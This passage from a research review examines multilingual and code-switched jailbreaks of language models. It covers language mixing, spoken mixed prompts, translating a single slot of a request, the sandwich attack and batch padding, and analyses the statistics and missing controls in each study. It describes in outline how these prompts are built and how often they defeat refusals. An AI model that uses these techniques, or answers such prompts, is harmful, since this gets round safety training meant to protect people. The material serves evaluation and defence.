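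Mixing just two languages can have a large effect, but some pairs have almost none. GPT-4o's rate was 23% when Vietnamese and Thai were mixed, compared with 2.5% for Vietnamese alone. With English and Chinese, a common combination in real life, it was 4.2%, barely above the 3.3% for Chinese alone.

Song and colleagues attribute part of the variation to language families and word structure, but their language labels are too unreliable to support this. They class Latvian as a Slavic language whose words hardly change form, when it is a Baltic language with many inflectional endings. They also place Irish and Greek outside the Indo-European family, although both belong to it.

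Their explanation for the whole effect is that mixing makes a model uncertain. They measured the entropy of the first token of each answer,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to token *x*. Entropy is zero when the model is sure of the token and grows as it spreads its probability over more options. For GPT-4o's safe answers, it was between 0.35 and 0.70 in single languages and between 1.19 and 1.42 in mixtures. But a model that has to answer in four languages can start in any of them. An even choice among four options already has an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms), which is more than the observed increase. The measurement is compatible with confusion about the request, but it could equally reflect a free choice of first language.

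### Lost refusals that become deflections

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) counted deflections separately. They translated 100 harmful prompts into German, Spanish, French and Italian, and native speakers checked the translations. GPT-4o then mixed each pair of languages by replacing roughly half the words, and a text-to-speech program read the prompts aloud. The researchers played the recordings to nine models that accept audio. The table gives the averages.

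| Spoken prompt | Refusal (%) | Deflection (%) | Unsafe answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| English and another language | 79.3 | 3.7 | 17.0 |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8 | 9.3 | 20.9 |

Mixing English with another language made little difference. When the mix did not include English, refusals fell by about 12 points, while deflections rose by 7 and unsafe answers by only about 5. The split between deflections and unsafe answers is somewhat uncertain, because the human annotators who checked the judge disagreed most about that distinction. They almost never confused a refusal with an unsafe answer.

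The first row includes prompts in English, which generally drew the fewest unsafe answers, while the last row has no English. A fairer baseline for a German and Italian mixture would be the average of German alone and Italian alone, which would probably show a smaller effect of mixing. The models also varied a great deal. SALMoNN, an open model, refused 72% of the prompts in one language and 84% of those that mixed two non-English languages, the reverse of the usual pattern. Because the test was spoken, some failures may come from misrecognized speech, so the rates don't carry over directly to text.

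### Translating one component at a time

Word-by-word mixing changes a prompt's language, grammar and familiarity all at once, while a component test changes less. Minionese, a 2026 benchmark by Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless twin and translates only the words that differ. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the closest design to their own. For the earlier diary prompt, the twin might be "Explain how to read my sister's diary at her request", and a tester would translate only "without her knowing". Minionese covers 18 languages and always leaves the shared context in English. It doesn't test the reverse, where the harmful words stay in English and the instruction is translated, so it cannot show whether translating the harmful part has a different effect from translating the instruction.

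Zhou and colleagues built that reversal in October 2026. They divide each prompt into a request slot (what the model should produce) and an operation slot (the harmful act). In the diary prompt, "Explain" fills the request slot and "read my sister's diary" the operation slot. The remaining words form a frame, which always stays in English. Each slot can be in English, Chinese or Spanish, independently of the other, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 configurations. Two of them look like this:

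- Spanish request slot: "Explica how to read my sister's diary without her knowing."
- Spanish operation slot: "Explain how to leer el diario de mi hermana without her knowing."

The study's main comparison is between these two prompts. Both contain the same two languages, describe the same behaviour and have exactly one translated span. Zhou and colleagues required equal numbers of translated spans because in their pilot they had translated phrases such as "without her knowing" along with the operation slot, so one prompt often had two translated spans and the other had one. By one way of counting, the gap in unsafe compliance was 13 points where the numbers differed and zero where they matched. But the matched and unmatched cases covered different behaviours, and the result changed with the way of counting, so the pilot gave a reason for caution more than a finding.

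To make the prompts, the researchers took 300 harmful behaviours from AdvBench and HarmBench and had three language models mark the two slots. At least two models agreed on both slots for 245 behaviours. Google's translation service then translated the text in each slot separately, and a program put it back into the English sentence. A judge model checked whether each composed prompt kept its meaning and was readable. A behaviour stayed in the study only if all nine versions passed, which left 190.

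The table shows the refusal rates of four models for the nine configurations, as labelled by the second of two judge models.

| Request slot | Operation slot | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | DeepSeek (%) | GPT-5.4-mini (%) | Mistral Small 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 96.3 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 88.9 |
| Spanish | English | 95.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 88.4 |
| English | Spanish | 89.4 | 89.5 | 99.5 | 76.3 |
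| Chinese | English | 93.2 | 95.8 | 98.9 | 81.6 |
| English | Chinese | 88.2 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 79.5 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 88.4 | 90.0 | 99.5 | 77.9 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 87.3 | 94.2 | 98.4 | 75.8 |
| Spanish | Chinese | 85.7 | 93.7 | 98.9 | 79.5 |
| Chinese | Spanish | 88.8 | 90.0 | 99.5 | 74.7 |

For Spanish, most of the drop in refusals comes from translating the operation slot. Mistral refused 88.4% of the prompts when only the request slot was in Spanish, almost as many as in English, but 76.3% when only the operation slot was in Spanish. Translating both slots made little further difference. GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly everything, so this test could hardly detect a language effect in that model.

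### Testing a difference between pairs

Zhou and colleagues define a swap as the refusal rate when only the request slot is translated minus the refusal rate when only the operation slot is translated. The next table uses the first judge's labels, as does their main analysis. The last column counts the behaviours for which a model refused only one of the two versions.

| Model | Language | Swap (points) | 95% interval | Refused only with request slot translated : only with operation slot translated |
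|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Spanish | +5.3 | 1.6 to 9.1 | 12 : 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chinese | +5.3 | 1.1 to 9.5 | 13 : 3 |
| DeepSeek | Spanish | +5.3 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 12 : 2 |
| DeepSeek | Chinese | −0.5 | −2.6 to 1.6 | 2 : 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Spanish | +0.5 | 0.0 to 1.6 | 1 : 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Chinese | +1.6 | −0.5 to 4.2 | 4 : 1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Spanish | +13.7 | 8.4 to 18.9 | 28 : 2 |
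| Mistral Small 4 | Chinese | +2.6 | −3.2 to 8.4 | 18 : 13 |

DeepSeek's Spanish row shows how the paired test works. There are 190 behaviours, each with two versions. For 176 of them, DeepSeek either refused both versions or refused neither, so these pairs contain no information about which slot matters. In the other 14, the discordant pairs, it refused only one version. Twelve went one way and two the other, so the swap is

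(12 − 2) ÷ 190 = 5.3 percentage points.

If the choice of slot made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, is

*p* = 2 × (91 + 14 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁴ = 212 ÷ 16,384 = 0.013.

The numbers in the bracket are the numbers of ways to get 12, 13 or 14 heads in 14 tosses. A test that ignored the pairing would compare two overall refusal rates without using the fact that the same behaviours appear on both sides of the comparison.

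A *p* of 0.013 would usually count as significant, but the researchers ran several tests, and each extra test makes it likelier that at least one looks significant by luck. They had chosen six tests for the two main models in advance: the four swaps and, for each model, the difference between its Spanish and Chinese swaps. They corrected for the number of tests with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest *p* by six, the next by five and so on, and raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. The smallest *p* came from DeepSeek's difference between languages. The next was 0.013, which becomes 5 × 0.013, or about 0.065. All three positive swaps for Gemini and DeepSeek end up at that value, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

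Under the researchers' own plan, no swap for the two main models was significant. DeepSeek's 5.8-point difference between Spanish and Chinese remained significant after the correction (p = 0.002). The swaps missed significance only narrowly, though. With the second judge's labels, the Spanish swaps for both main models are significant after the same correction (p = 0.017 and p = 0.025).

The result for Mistral's Spanish swap is much clearer. Its 28-to-2 split remains significant after correction for twelve tests across all four models (corrected *p* ≈ 0.00001). Zhou and colleagues call it exploratory because they added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini after seeing the first results. I would be surprised if chance explained it, but it comes from one model, one language and one set of behaviours.

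The averages across configurations provide firmer evidence for the two main models. Translating the operation slot lowered Gemini's refusal rate by 8.3 points in Chinese and 6.7 in Spanish, and DeepSeek's by 6.3 in Spanish. All three results remain significant after correction for all 46 tests on these models. The researchers detected no such effect for the request slot. However, these averages compare prompts with different numbers of translated spans, a problem the swaps avoid.

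### Did the models understand, and did the judges agree?

Here, the lost refusals mostly became unsafe compliance, whereas in the spoken test more became deflections than unsafe answers. Mistral's refusal rate was 13.7 points lower with a Spanish operation slot than with a Spanish request slot, and its unsafe compliance rate was 11.1 points higher. For Gemini in Spanish, the differences were 5.3 and 5.9 points.

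To check comprehension, Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini in a separate run to identify the request and the operation in each prompt. It got both right for 70.4% of the prompts. Among behaviours for which Gemini had understood both versions, the Spanish swap was 4.6 points and the Chinese swap 6.0, close to the original 5.3. So misunderstanding does not seem to explain the swaps. A known weakness of this check is that translation itself affects which prompts Gemini understands, so selecting on comprehension leaves a different and perhaps easier set of behaviours.

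The two judges, from Anthropic and Alibaba, agreed on whether an answer was a refusal in about 98% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek. Two people also labelled a sample of 185 answers from all four models. The judges matched the final human labels on refusal for 182 and 183 of these answers, and on unsafe compliance for 178 and 177. Nearly all the errors on unsafe compliance were answers that a judge marked unsafe and the people did not. These errors matter because few answers were unsafe. The people found 15, while the judges marked 20 and 21.

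Comparisons between configurations may be more reliable than the absolute rates. In the pilot, changing the judge raised Gemini's overall rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the estimated effect of translating the operation slot fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. When a judge is too strict across all configurations, many of its errors cancel in a comparison between them.

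### What the component test leaves open

Across the 190 behaviours, the Chinese translation of the operation slot averages 14.3 characters, and that of the request slot averages 6.1. Translating the operation slot therefore adds more than twice as much Chinese, and the extra Chinese text might lower refusals wherever it appeared in the prompt. A better comparison would match the amount of translated text as well as the number of translated spans.

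The operation slot is also harder to translate. When Zhou and colleagues translated the spans back into English, the request spans were closer to their original wording than the operation spans were. The researchers therefore split the behaviours into two groups, according to which span was closer to the original after back-translation. The three positive swaps for Gemini and DeepSeek stayed positive in both groups, though the smaller groups had too few behaviours for precise estimates.

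Even so, the design cannot separate a language effect from a translation effect, because translating the operation slot can soften the harm. In the diary prompt, for instance, the confusion with a newspaper arises only when the tester translates that slot. Translating "Explain" as *Explica* leaves the harmful words unchanged. A model that refused the prompt with *Explica* but answered the one with the translated operation slot might be weaker at recognising harm in Spanish, or it might have read a milder request.

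The selection of behaviours also limits the results. None of the 45 copyright behaviours in the original sample were kept, and only 3 of the 20 about chemical or biological harm were. The judge that checked the prompts caused much of this loss. It rejected 24 copyright prompts for having lost their meaning, even though they were the unchanged English originals. It often returned no verdict on the chemical and biological prompts, perhaps because it refused to process them. The results therefore apply mainly to the remaining behaviours, which involve crime, harassment and misinformation.

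Both languages are high-resource, and the study used a single translation system. The researchers also built harmless prompts in the same way, but only 50 passed the filter. On those 50, the swaps produced changes of −8 to +6 points, none distinguishable from zero, so it is unclear whether the effect is specific to harmful requests.

### A framing sentence in another language

Zhou and colleagues kept the frame in English throughout, so their results cannot show what happens when the words around a request change language. To find out, a tester needs to try all four combinations of two versions of the frame and two versions of the request. For example, the frame could be "Answer with a short list" and the request could be the diary prompt. Each letter stands for the refusal rate in its cell.

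| | Request in English | Request in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| **Frame in English** | *A* | *B* |
| **Frame in Spanish** | *C* | *D* |

*A* − *C* is the drop in refusals when the frame of an English request changes to Spanish. *A* − *B* is the drop when the request changes and the frame stays in English. The effect of mixing as such is the average of the two matched cells minus the average of the two mixed ones:

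mixing effect = (*A* + *D*)/2 − (*B* + *C*)/2

Each mixed prompt needs a control with the same frame in the request's own language. For an English request with a Spanish frame (*C*), that control is *A*. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the English requests when they stand alone, 85% when they follow an English frame and 83% when they follow a Spanish one. Adding the English frame lowers refusals by 10 points, perhaps because asking for a list makes the model more likely to produce one. Switching the frame to Spanish lowers them by only 2 more. Without the control, a tester would attribute the whole 12-point drop to mixing languages.

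Comparing the four cells also removes some translation effects. If translation made the Spanish frame more polite, and this lowered refusals equally in *C* and *D*, the change would cancel out of the mixing effect, since *D* is added and *C* is subtracted. If translation made the Spanish request milder, and this lowered refusals equally in *B* and *D*, that change would also cancel. These changes don't fully cancel if the wording of the frame or request matters more in one language combination than in another. A tester should also keep the language of the answer fixed, because asking for a mixed-language answer strongly affected GPT-4o in the test by Song and colleagues.

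Neither Song and colleagues, Yoo and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues ran this test. Deng and colleagues came closest in 2023, with a jailbreak instruction as the frame. GPT-3.5's unsafe rate was 72% when the instruction and the request were both in English (*A*), 81% on average when only the request was in another language (*B*) and 59% when both were (*D*). Since these are rates of unsafe answers, mixing makes the model less safe if the mixed cells are higher, that is, if

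(81 + *C*)/2 > (72 + 59)/2,

which is true when *C* is above 50%. Deng and colleagues did not measure *C*, the rate for an English request with the instruction in another language.

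## What is the sandwich attack, and what did its test show?

The sandwich attack places a harmful question, written in a single language, among harmless questions in other languages. Most mixed-language tests instead put several languages into one request. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2024) reported in *Sandwich Attack* that leading models gave harmful answers to such prompts more than half the time. Later writers usually treat this as a finding about language, and *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) classifies the attack as language mixing. But the test did not include an English-only version of the same prompt, and a 2026 study suggests that surrounding a harmful question with harmless ones can produce an effect of this size without any change of language.

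### How the prompt is built

A sandwich prompt contains five questions, each in a different language, and the third question is the harmful one. The prompt includes an instruction to answer each question in the language it is written in, so a full answer is also in five languages.

The sandwich attack prompt is quite different from the code-switched sentences that Yoo and colleagues built, because each of its questions is an ordinary sentence in one language. A model that works well in that language should process the harmful question as easily as if it stood alone. Any difficulty would come from handling five tasks at once.

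Upadhayay and Behzadan call their explanation "attention blink", after the attentional blink in psychology, in which people miss a second stimulus that closely follows a first. They propose that a model given two tasks, especially in different languages, processes the main one at the expense of the other. In the sandwich attack, the main task would be answering everything in the right language, and checking for harm would suffer.

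Their direct evidence is that a model, when they asked what it had been focusing on, usually replied that its main task was to answer the questions in the languages in which they were asked. This evidence is weak because the reply repeats the instruction in the prompt, and a model's description of its own processing may be wrong. The analogy is also loose. A person in an attentional blink misses the second stimulus, but a model that answers the harmful question in detail has plainly not missed it, and at most has overlooked that it is harmful.

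The researchers also suggest that safety mechanisms work poorly on long prompts, and that safety training covers individual languages but not mixtures of them. Only the second explanation depends on language.

### The test in 2024

The 50 harmful questions came from the Forbidden Question Set, which Shen and colleagues published in 2023. Ten were about illegal activity and five about each of eight other subjects, including fraud, malware and hate speech. The researchers translated the questions with Google's translation service. In the abstract, they count five models but name six: Bard, Gemini Pro, Llama-2-70B-Chat, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

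GPT-4 translated each answer into English and labelled it safe, unsafe or neutral. The researchers then repeated the labelling on translations by Google's service and reviewed GPT-4's labels by hand. The number of unsafe answers rose for GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama-2.

They claim an overall success rate above 50%, with safe answers only 38% of the time. The list of models that accompanies these figures leaves out Claude 3 Opus, which gave the most safe answers and the fewest unsafe ones. They probably added Claude late, since they call GPT-4 the safest model in the test just before reporting that Claude did better. Including Claude would lower the overall rate. In the extreme case, with the other five models at 50% and Claude at zero, the average would be

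5 × 50 ÷ 6 ≈ 42%.

Fifty questions also give only a rough estimate for any one model. If a model gave unsafe answers to half of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 64%.

Gemini Pro and Llama-2 sometimes deflected by replacing the harmful question with a different one and answering that, and Gemini Pro sometimes just copied out all the questions. Upadhayay and Behzadan attribute this to safety training. However, they also saw Gemini copy out prompts that contained no harmful question, so some of the copying was probably due to confusion.

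### Can models recognise harm in a mixed-language answer?

The researchers also had Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5-Turbo rate their own answers from 0 to 100 on six scales, such as potential danger and offensive content. GPT-4 rated the same answers. Each model rated the answers twice, once as written and once after translation into English. The ratings were higher after translation, and GPT-4's rose the most. A model that checks its own output might therefore miss a harmful mixed-language answer that it would flag in English.

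The size of the increase is hard to interpret because one of the six scales measures the answer's accuracy. A judge that understands an answer better in English may score it higher for accuracy without rating it more harmful. Translation could also make an answer sound more or less harmful than the original.

In a further comparison, Claude 3 labelled more of its own answers safe when it translated them itself than when Google's service translated them. This shows that the translation of the answers can change the measured success rate. Claude and GPT-4 disagreed on six answers, and a human annotator agreed with Claude on four of them, but six answers are too few to rank the two judges.

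### What changed besides the language

Unlike a single harmful question in English, a sandwich prompt contains several questions, puts the harmful one in a particular position and asks for answers in several languages. For some questions to Bard, Upadhayay and Behzadan also added deceptive context, which could reduce refusals in any language.

They also adjusted the template to each model after preliminary trials, so the models received different languages and instructions, and one received more questions than the others. This is a reasonable way to find out what a persistent attacker can achieve, but each adjustment is another try, which raises the success rate just as choosing among several languages does. The differences between models also partly reflect the differences between their prompts.

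One preliminary trial comes close to a control that the study lacks. The researchers translated five questions about privacy into five languages and asked Bard each one without any harmless questions alongside it. Bard answered 13 of the 25 (52%), ranging from one of five in one language to four of five in another. The overall rate is about the same as they claim for the full attack.

The two rates are not directly comparable, because the privacy questions were deliberately mild and answering one was not necessarily unsafe. Bard also refused a question about explosives in all five languages. Still, the researchers chose the language of Bard's harmful questions partly based on this trial, so Bard might have answered some of those questions without the sandwich.

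### The missing controls

To find out which change matters, a tester needs versions of the prompt that differ in one respect at a time. The table shows a factorial design, which combines each level of padding (the harmless questions) with each language. An extra condition mixes languages. Each symbol stands for the refusal rate in one condition. The letter shows the language (E for English, L for one other language, M for a mixture), and the small number shows how many questions the prompt contains.

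| | All in English | All in one other language | Harmful question in that language, padding in several others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful question alone** | E₁ | L₁ | – |
| **Harmful question with padding** | E₅ | L₅ | M₅ |

L₁ is the translated question alone, E₅ is an all-English sandwich, and L₅ is a single-language sandwich. The 2024 test measured the mixed-language sandwich (M₅), with variations between models. Upadhayay and Behzadan give no refusal rate for the English question alone (E₁), writing only that models decline harmful questions in English.

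The effect of padding in English is E₁ − E₅, and its effect in the other language is L₁ − L₅. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

interaction = (L₁ − L₅) − (E₁ − E₅)

If it is zero, padding removes as many refusals in one language as in the other, and if it is positive, padding removes more in the other language. The effect of mixing languages is L₅ − M₅, because both conditions have the same number of questions and the harmful question is in the same language in both.

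The next table gives five invented sets of refusal rates. In each set, the model refuses nearly every harmful question in English and far fewer in the mixed-language sandwich, but the drop has a different cause.

| E₁ | L₁ | E₅ | L₅ | M₅ | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Padding lowers refusals, whatever the language |
| 95 | 50 | 95 | 50 | 50 | Translating the question lowers refusals, with or without padding |
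| 95 | 80 | 70 | 55 | 55 | Translation and padding each lower refusals, and the effects add up |
| 95 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | Each has little effect alone, but together they lower refusals sharply |
| 95 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 50 | Mixing several languages lowers refusals |

A tester who measures only E₁ and M₅ can't tell the first row from the second. A developer would need to fix one with more safety training on prompts that contain several questions, and the other with more safety training in languages other than English.

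A fair comparison keeps the harmful question in the same position, keeps the meaning of the harmless questions the same in every language, and gives every model the same templates, without deceptive context. The language of the answers needs a separate check, because telling the model to answer each question in the language it is written in produces answers in one language for E₅ and L₅ but in five for M₅. A tester could run M₅ again and ask for all the answers in the language of the harmful question.

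Even then, the design separates the effect of padding from the effect of language, but not a language effect from a translation effect, since either could cause a drop from E₁ to L₁.

### Two models, one wrapper

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested HarmBench requests in ten languages, with and without jailbreak text around them. The results show how much the interaction between language and jailbreak text can matter. The table gives the unsafe response rates for one kind of jailbreak text in English and Swahili.

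| Model | English, plain (%) | English, with jailbreak text (%) | Swahili, plain (%) | Swahili, with jailbreak text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 61.0 | 5.5 | 62.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 29.5 |

With GPT-4o, the jailbreak text raised the unsafe rate by 57.0 points in English and 56.5 in Swahili, so the language made almost no difference. With Claude Sonnet 4, the jailbreak text had no effect in English but added 23.5 points in Swahili. Someone who saw only the last column would miss this contrast and think that GPT-4o had the bigger problem with Swahili.

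Claude's rate with this text was highest in Swahili, but the effect did not simply follow a language's resource level. The rate was 19.0% in Spanish and 6.0% in Telugu.

### Harmful questions among harmless ones in English

In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested close equivalents of two of the five conditions on recent models. They studied batch prompting, which means putting several questions into one prompt to save computing costs. They compared harmful questions asked alone with the same questions asked among harmless ones, using only English benchmarks. In the main test, the harmless questions were school mathematics problems. Three safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful.

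| Attack success rate (%) | JailbreakBench, alone | JailbreakBench, in a batch | StrongREJECT, alone | StrongREJECT, in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 55.0 | 0.6 | 71.3 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.0 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.0 | 52.0 | 0.3 | 40.6 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.0 | 66.0 | 0.3 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0 | 53.0 | 0.6 | 59.1 |

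Most of these rates are as high as the one Upadhayay and Behzadan claimed for five languages, so an effect of that size does not require a second language. This doesn't prove that padding caused the 2024 result, since the models, questions and judges were all different, but that result on its own is poor evidence of a language effect.

The details of the padding also affect the rates a great deal. When the harmful question was in the middle of seven, as in a sandwich, the rates were 42% for Llama, 14% for Phi and 44% for GPT-5.3-Chat. In other positions, Llama's rate ranged from 5% to 48%. Phi's rate was 65% with one kind of harmless question and 12% with another. A comparison between languages could easily be wrong if the position or subject of the questions changed along with the language.

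Kim and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect harm from the open models' internal activity. As the number of questions grew, the probes could still detect harm at the harmful question itself, but the signal faded at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. This resembles the attention blink in one respect, since the model registers the harm without acting on it. But the fading happened in English, so mixed languages aren't needed to explain it.

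Training on prompts with several questions largely removed the weakness. After preference optimisation on 500 five-question examples, Llama's attack success rate on JailbreakBench, averaged over different positions of the harmful question, fell from 41.3% to 0.5%. The model's earlier safety training had apparently not carried over to such prompts, much as English refusal training can fail to carry over to other languages.

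### Later tests of the sandwich

No one is known to have repeated the 2024 test on chat models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have instead used sandwich prompts to test guard models, which screen prompts for harm before a chat model answers them.

In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) tested their own guard on 100 such prompts, half of them harmful. It classified 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 and the 50% expected from guessing. Their guard translates the questions into English one by one before it judges them.

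An independent group found a larger drop. In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) put MultiJail prompts into sandwich attacks and tested six guards. They scored each guard by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Llama Guard 3's score fell from 77 to 9 out of 100. Their own guard, which reasons about a prompt before labelling it, fell only from 97 to 92.

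Yang and colleagues report no scores for an English sandwich, so their results also don't show what caused the drop. The batch study suggests that padding could account for much of it. Kim and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, a newer version, flagged 92% of harmful English questions when each appeared alone but only 46% when each appeared in a batch of five English questions.

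## Why does translation change the prompt as well as its language?

A translated prompt is rarely what a speaker of the language would have typed. Translators pick the wrong word, tone down slang or refuse to translate, and even an accurate translation can sound slightly foreign. These problems may raise or lower the refusal rate.

Researchers call this a distribution shift, meaning that the test data come from a different population than the data of interest. Suppose *X* is a prompt drawn at random from an English benchmark and *T*(*X*) is its translation. *P*(*y*) is the probability that *T*(*X*) is the text *y*, and *Q*(*y*) is the probability that a speaker of the target language, making a request of this kind, would write *y*. A shift occurs whenever *P* and *Q* differ.

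If the model refuses the text *y* with probability *r*(*y*), the test measures the average of *r* under *P*, while the tester wants the average under *Q*. The error is

bias = Σ [*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)] *r*(*y*),

where the sum runs over all possible prompts. Suppose speakers use a blunt slang word for something half the time and a neutral word the other half, and the model refuses 95% of the blunt requests and 75% of the neutral ones. The true refusal rate is 85%. With a translator who always chooses the neutral word, the test gives 75%, and with one who always chooses the blunt word, it gives 95%. The model and the language are the same in both tests.

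### Key words that come out wrong

MultiJail should have fewer mistranslations than most benchmarks, because native speakers translated it. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to compare all 315 translations in their language with the English originals, 945 pairs in all. The raters scored 40 pairs as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable faults in another 66, about 11% in total. Other raters might have found fewer faults, because each language had only one rater and the raters were told to choose the lower score when in doubt.

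The table paraphrases four of the worst cases. The last column gives the share of the tested models' answers that a judge model scored as safe.

| English request | What the translation asks about | Language | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-wiring a car | Warming a car | Bengali | 43 |
| Selling drugs | Selling medicine | Bengali | 70 |
| Attacking a country with nuclear weapons | Letting a country build nuclear weapons | Bengali | 69 |
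| Drugging someone's drink | Secretly drinking it | Chinese | 91 |

The first row is odd because advice on warming a car is harmless. Some models or the judge may have guessed the intended question, since the Bengali sentence still mentions the car's alarm. The judge's scale also had no grade for a helpful answer to a harmless misreading. It ran from clear refusal to full compliance, with a separate mark for irrelevant or incoherent answers.

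Errors like these can explain only small differences in unsafe rates between languages. If all 40 bad translations turned a refusal into an unsafe answer, the unsafe rate across the three languages would rise by 40 ÷ 945 = 4.2 percentage points. Mistranslation could therefore account for a gap the size of GPT-4's on MultiJail in 2023, which was 2.5 points between English and Chinese. GPT-3.5's unsafe rate of 28% in Bengali is too high to explain this way, because even if all 40 errors were in Bengali, they would affect less than 13% of the Bengali prompts.

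Zhang and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much less safe the models were on each translated prompt than expected from its English version and the language overall. Six of the 50 largest gaps were on badly translated prompts, compared with about two expected by chance. Across all prompts, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps.

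Automatic quality scores would probably have missed many of the errors. Across four common scores, the average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese, where 1 means perfect agreement.

### Softened slang and foreign concepts

Some translations keep most of the literal meaning but lose the word that signals a crime. The English word "hot-wire" suggests theft on its own. The Chinese version of the prompt about hot-wiring a car asks how to start the car by connecting its wires, which a mechanic might also ask. The rater noted that the illegal intent was weaker in the translation.

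Losing slang in translation may also raise refusals. Yoo and colleagues found that a language model's formal translations drew more refusals than human translations did, and they suspected that the loss of slang was the reason.

Other prompts lose force because they refer to something foreign. One MultiJail prompt asks for a person's Social Security number, an American identifier that may mean little to a Bengali speaker. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 prompts with perfect translation scores and very large gaps in safety, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. In five of these, the request came across differently in the target culture, for instance as less threatening or less specific. But the researchers report no comparison group of prompts with small gaps. American references may be just as common in those prompts, so the 12 cases don't establish that foreign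 concepts caused the gaps.

Replacing the Social Security number with a local identity number would make the Bengali prompt more natural, but the English and Bengali prompts would then ask for different things. This difference is acceptable in a test of how a model treats Bengali speakers, but it is a problem in a test meant to isolate the effect of the language.

### Correct translations that still read as translations

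Translationese can remain even when every word is right. It consists mostly of statistical traces, with common words and sentence patterns appearing at slightly different rates than in texts composed in the language. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell translated and original texts apart. The classifiers relied on features such as sentence length, sequences of parts of speech and the frequency of function words, which carry grammar more than content. In German, for example, frequent use of *auch* ("also") points to original writing, and *äußerst* ("extremely") points to translation.

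The classifiers were right 99.8% of the time in German and Spanish on samples of about 2,000 tokens from European Parliament speeches. On a smaller collection limited to confirmed native speakers, accuracy was 96.7% in German and 88.5% in Spanish, so quirks of the first dataset may have raised the earlier scores. Accuracy on Pashto Wikipedia text was 87.5%.

In the formula above, a classifier this accurate shows that *P* and *Q* hardly overlap for texts of that length. It gives no information about *r*, because a model might refuse translated and original prompts equally often. A classifier that counts words over several pages also has little data in a 15-word prompt.

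Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, therefore developed a score for individual translations. They had a large language model translate the same English passages into Chinese twice, once literally and once idiomatically. They then fine-tuned two copies of a small language model, one on the literal translations and the other on the idiomatic ones. For a source text *x* and its translation *y*, the index is

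T-index = log *p*₁(*y* | *x*) − log *p*₂(*y* | *x*),

where *p*₁ is the probability that the literal copy assigns to the translation and *p*₂ the probability that the idiomatic copy assigns to it. If the two logarithms are −40 and −46, the index is 6, and the translation is e⁶ ≈ 400 times as probable under the literal copy. Both copies learned from the same source passages, so the influence of subject and genre should largely cancel out.

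On new passages from the novel that supplied the training texts, the index separated literal from idiomatic translations with 95.8% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% for other genres and for another translating model, but fell to 79% for German and 82% for French. The index did less well on ordinary translations, which nobody had deliberately made literal or idiomatic. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.42 at best, and the human ratings also agreed only weakly with one another (kappa = 0.29).

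Liu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their index and standard measures of translation quality. A set of test prompts can therefore score well on quality and still be recognisably translated.

Asking a language model to write prompts directly in the target language doesn't fully avoid the problem. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote texts directly in German, Valentini and colleagues' German classifier labelled 60% of them as translated. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figure was 38%. A native speaker who checked a small sample of sentences marked none of Gemini's as translated. Language models also wrote the prompts in RefusEU, the European test described earlier, so those prompts may carry similar traces that a native reader would miss.

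Neither study tested whether translationese changes refusals, and it isn't obvious whether it would make them more or less common. If a developer made its Spanish safety training examples by translating English ones, translated test prompts would resemble those examples more closely than prompts written by Spanish speakers would.

### Longer prompts and shorter answers

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the same sentence often takes more tokens in other languages than in English. This extra length does not seem to explain the lost refusals on MultiJail, where Zhang and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.01) between how much longer a prompt became in translation and the size of its safety gap.

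Token counts may matter more for answers. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* capped answers to safety prompts at 768 tokens, which cut off more answers in other languages than in English. An unfinished answer gives less help, so this makes models look less harmful outside English. The limit has little effect on the refusal rate, because a refusal usually comes in the first sentences.

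### Translators that refuse the job

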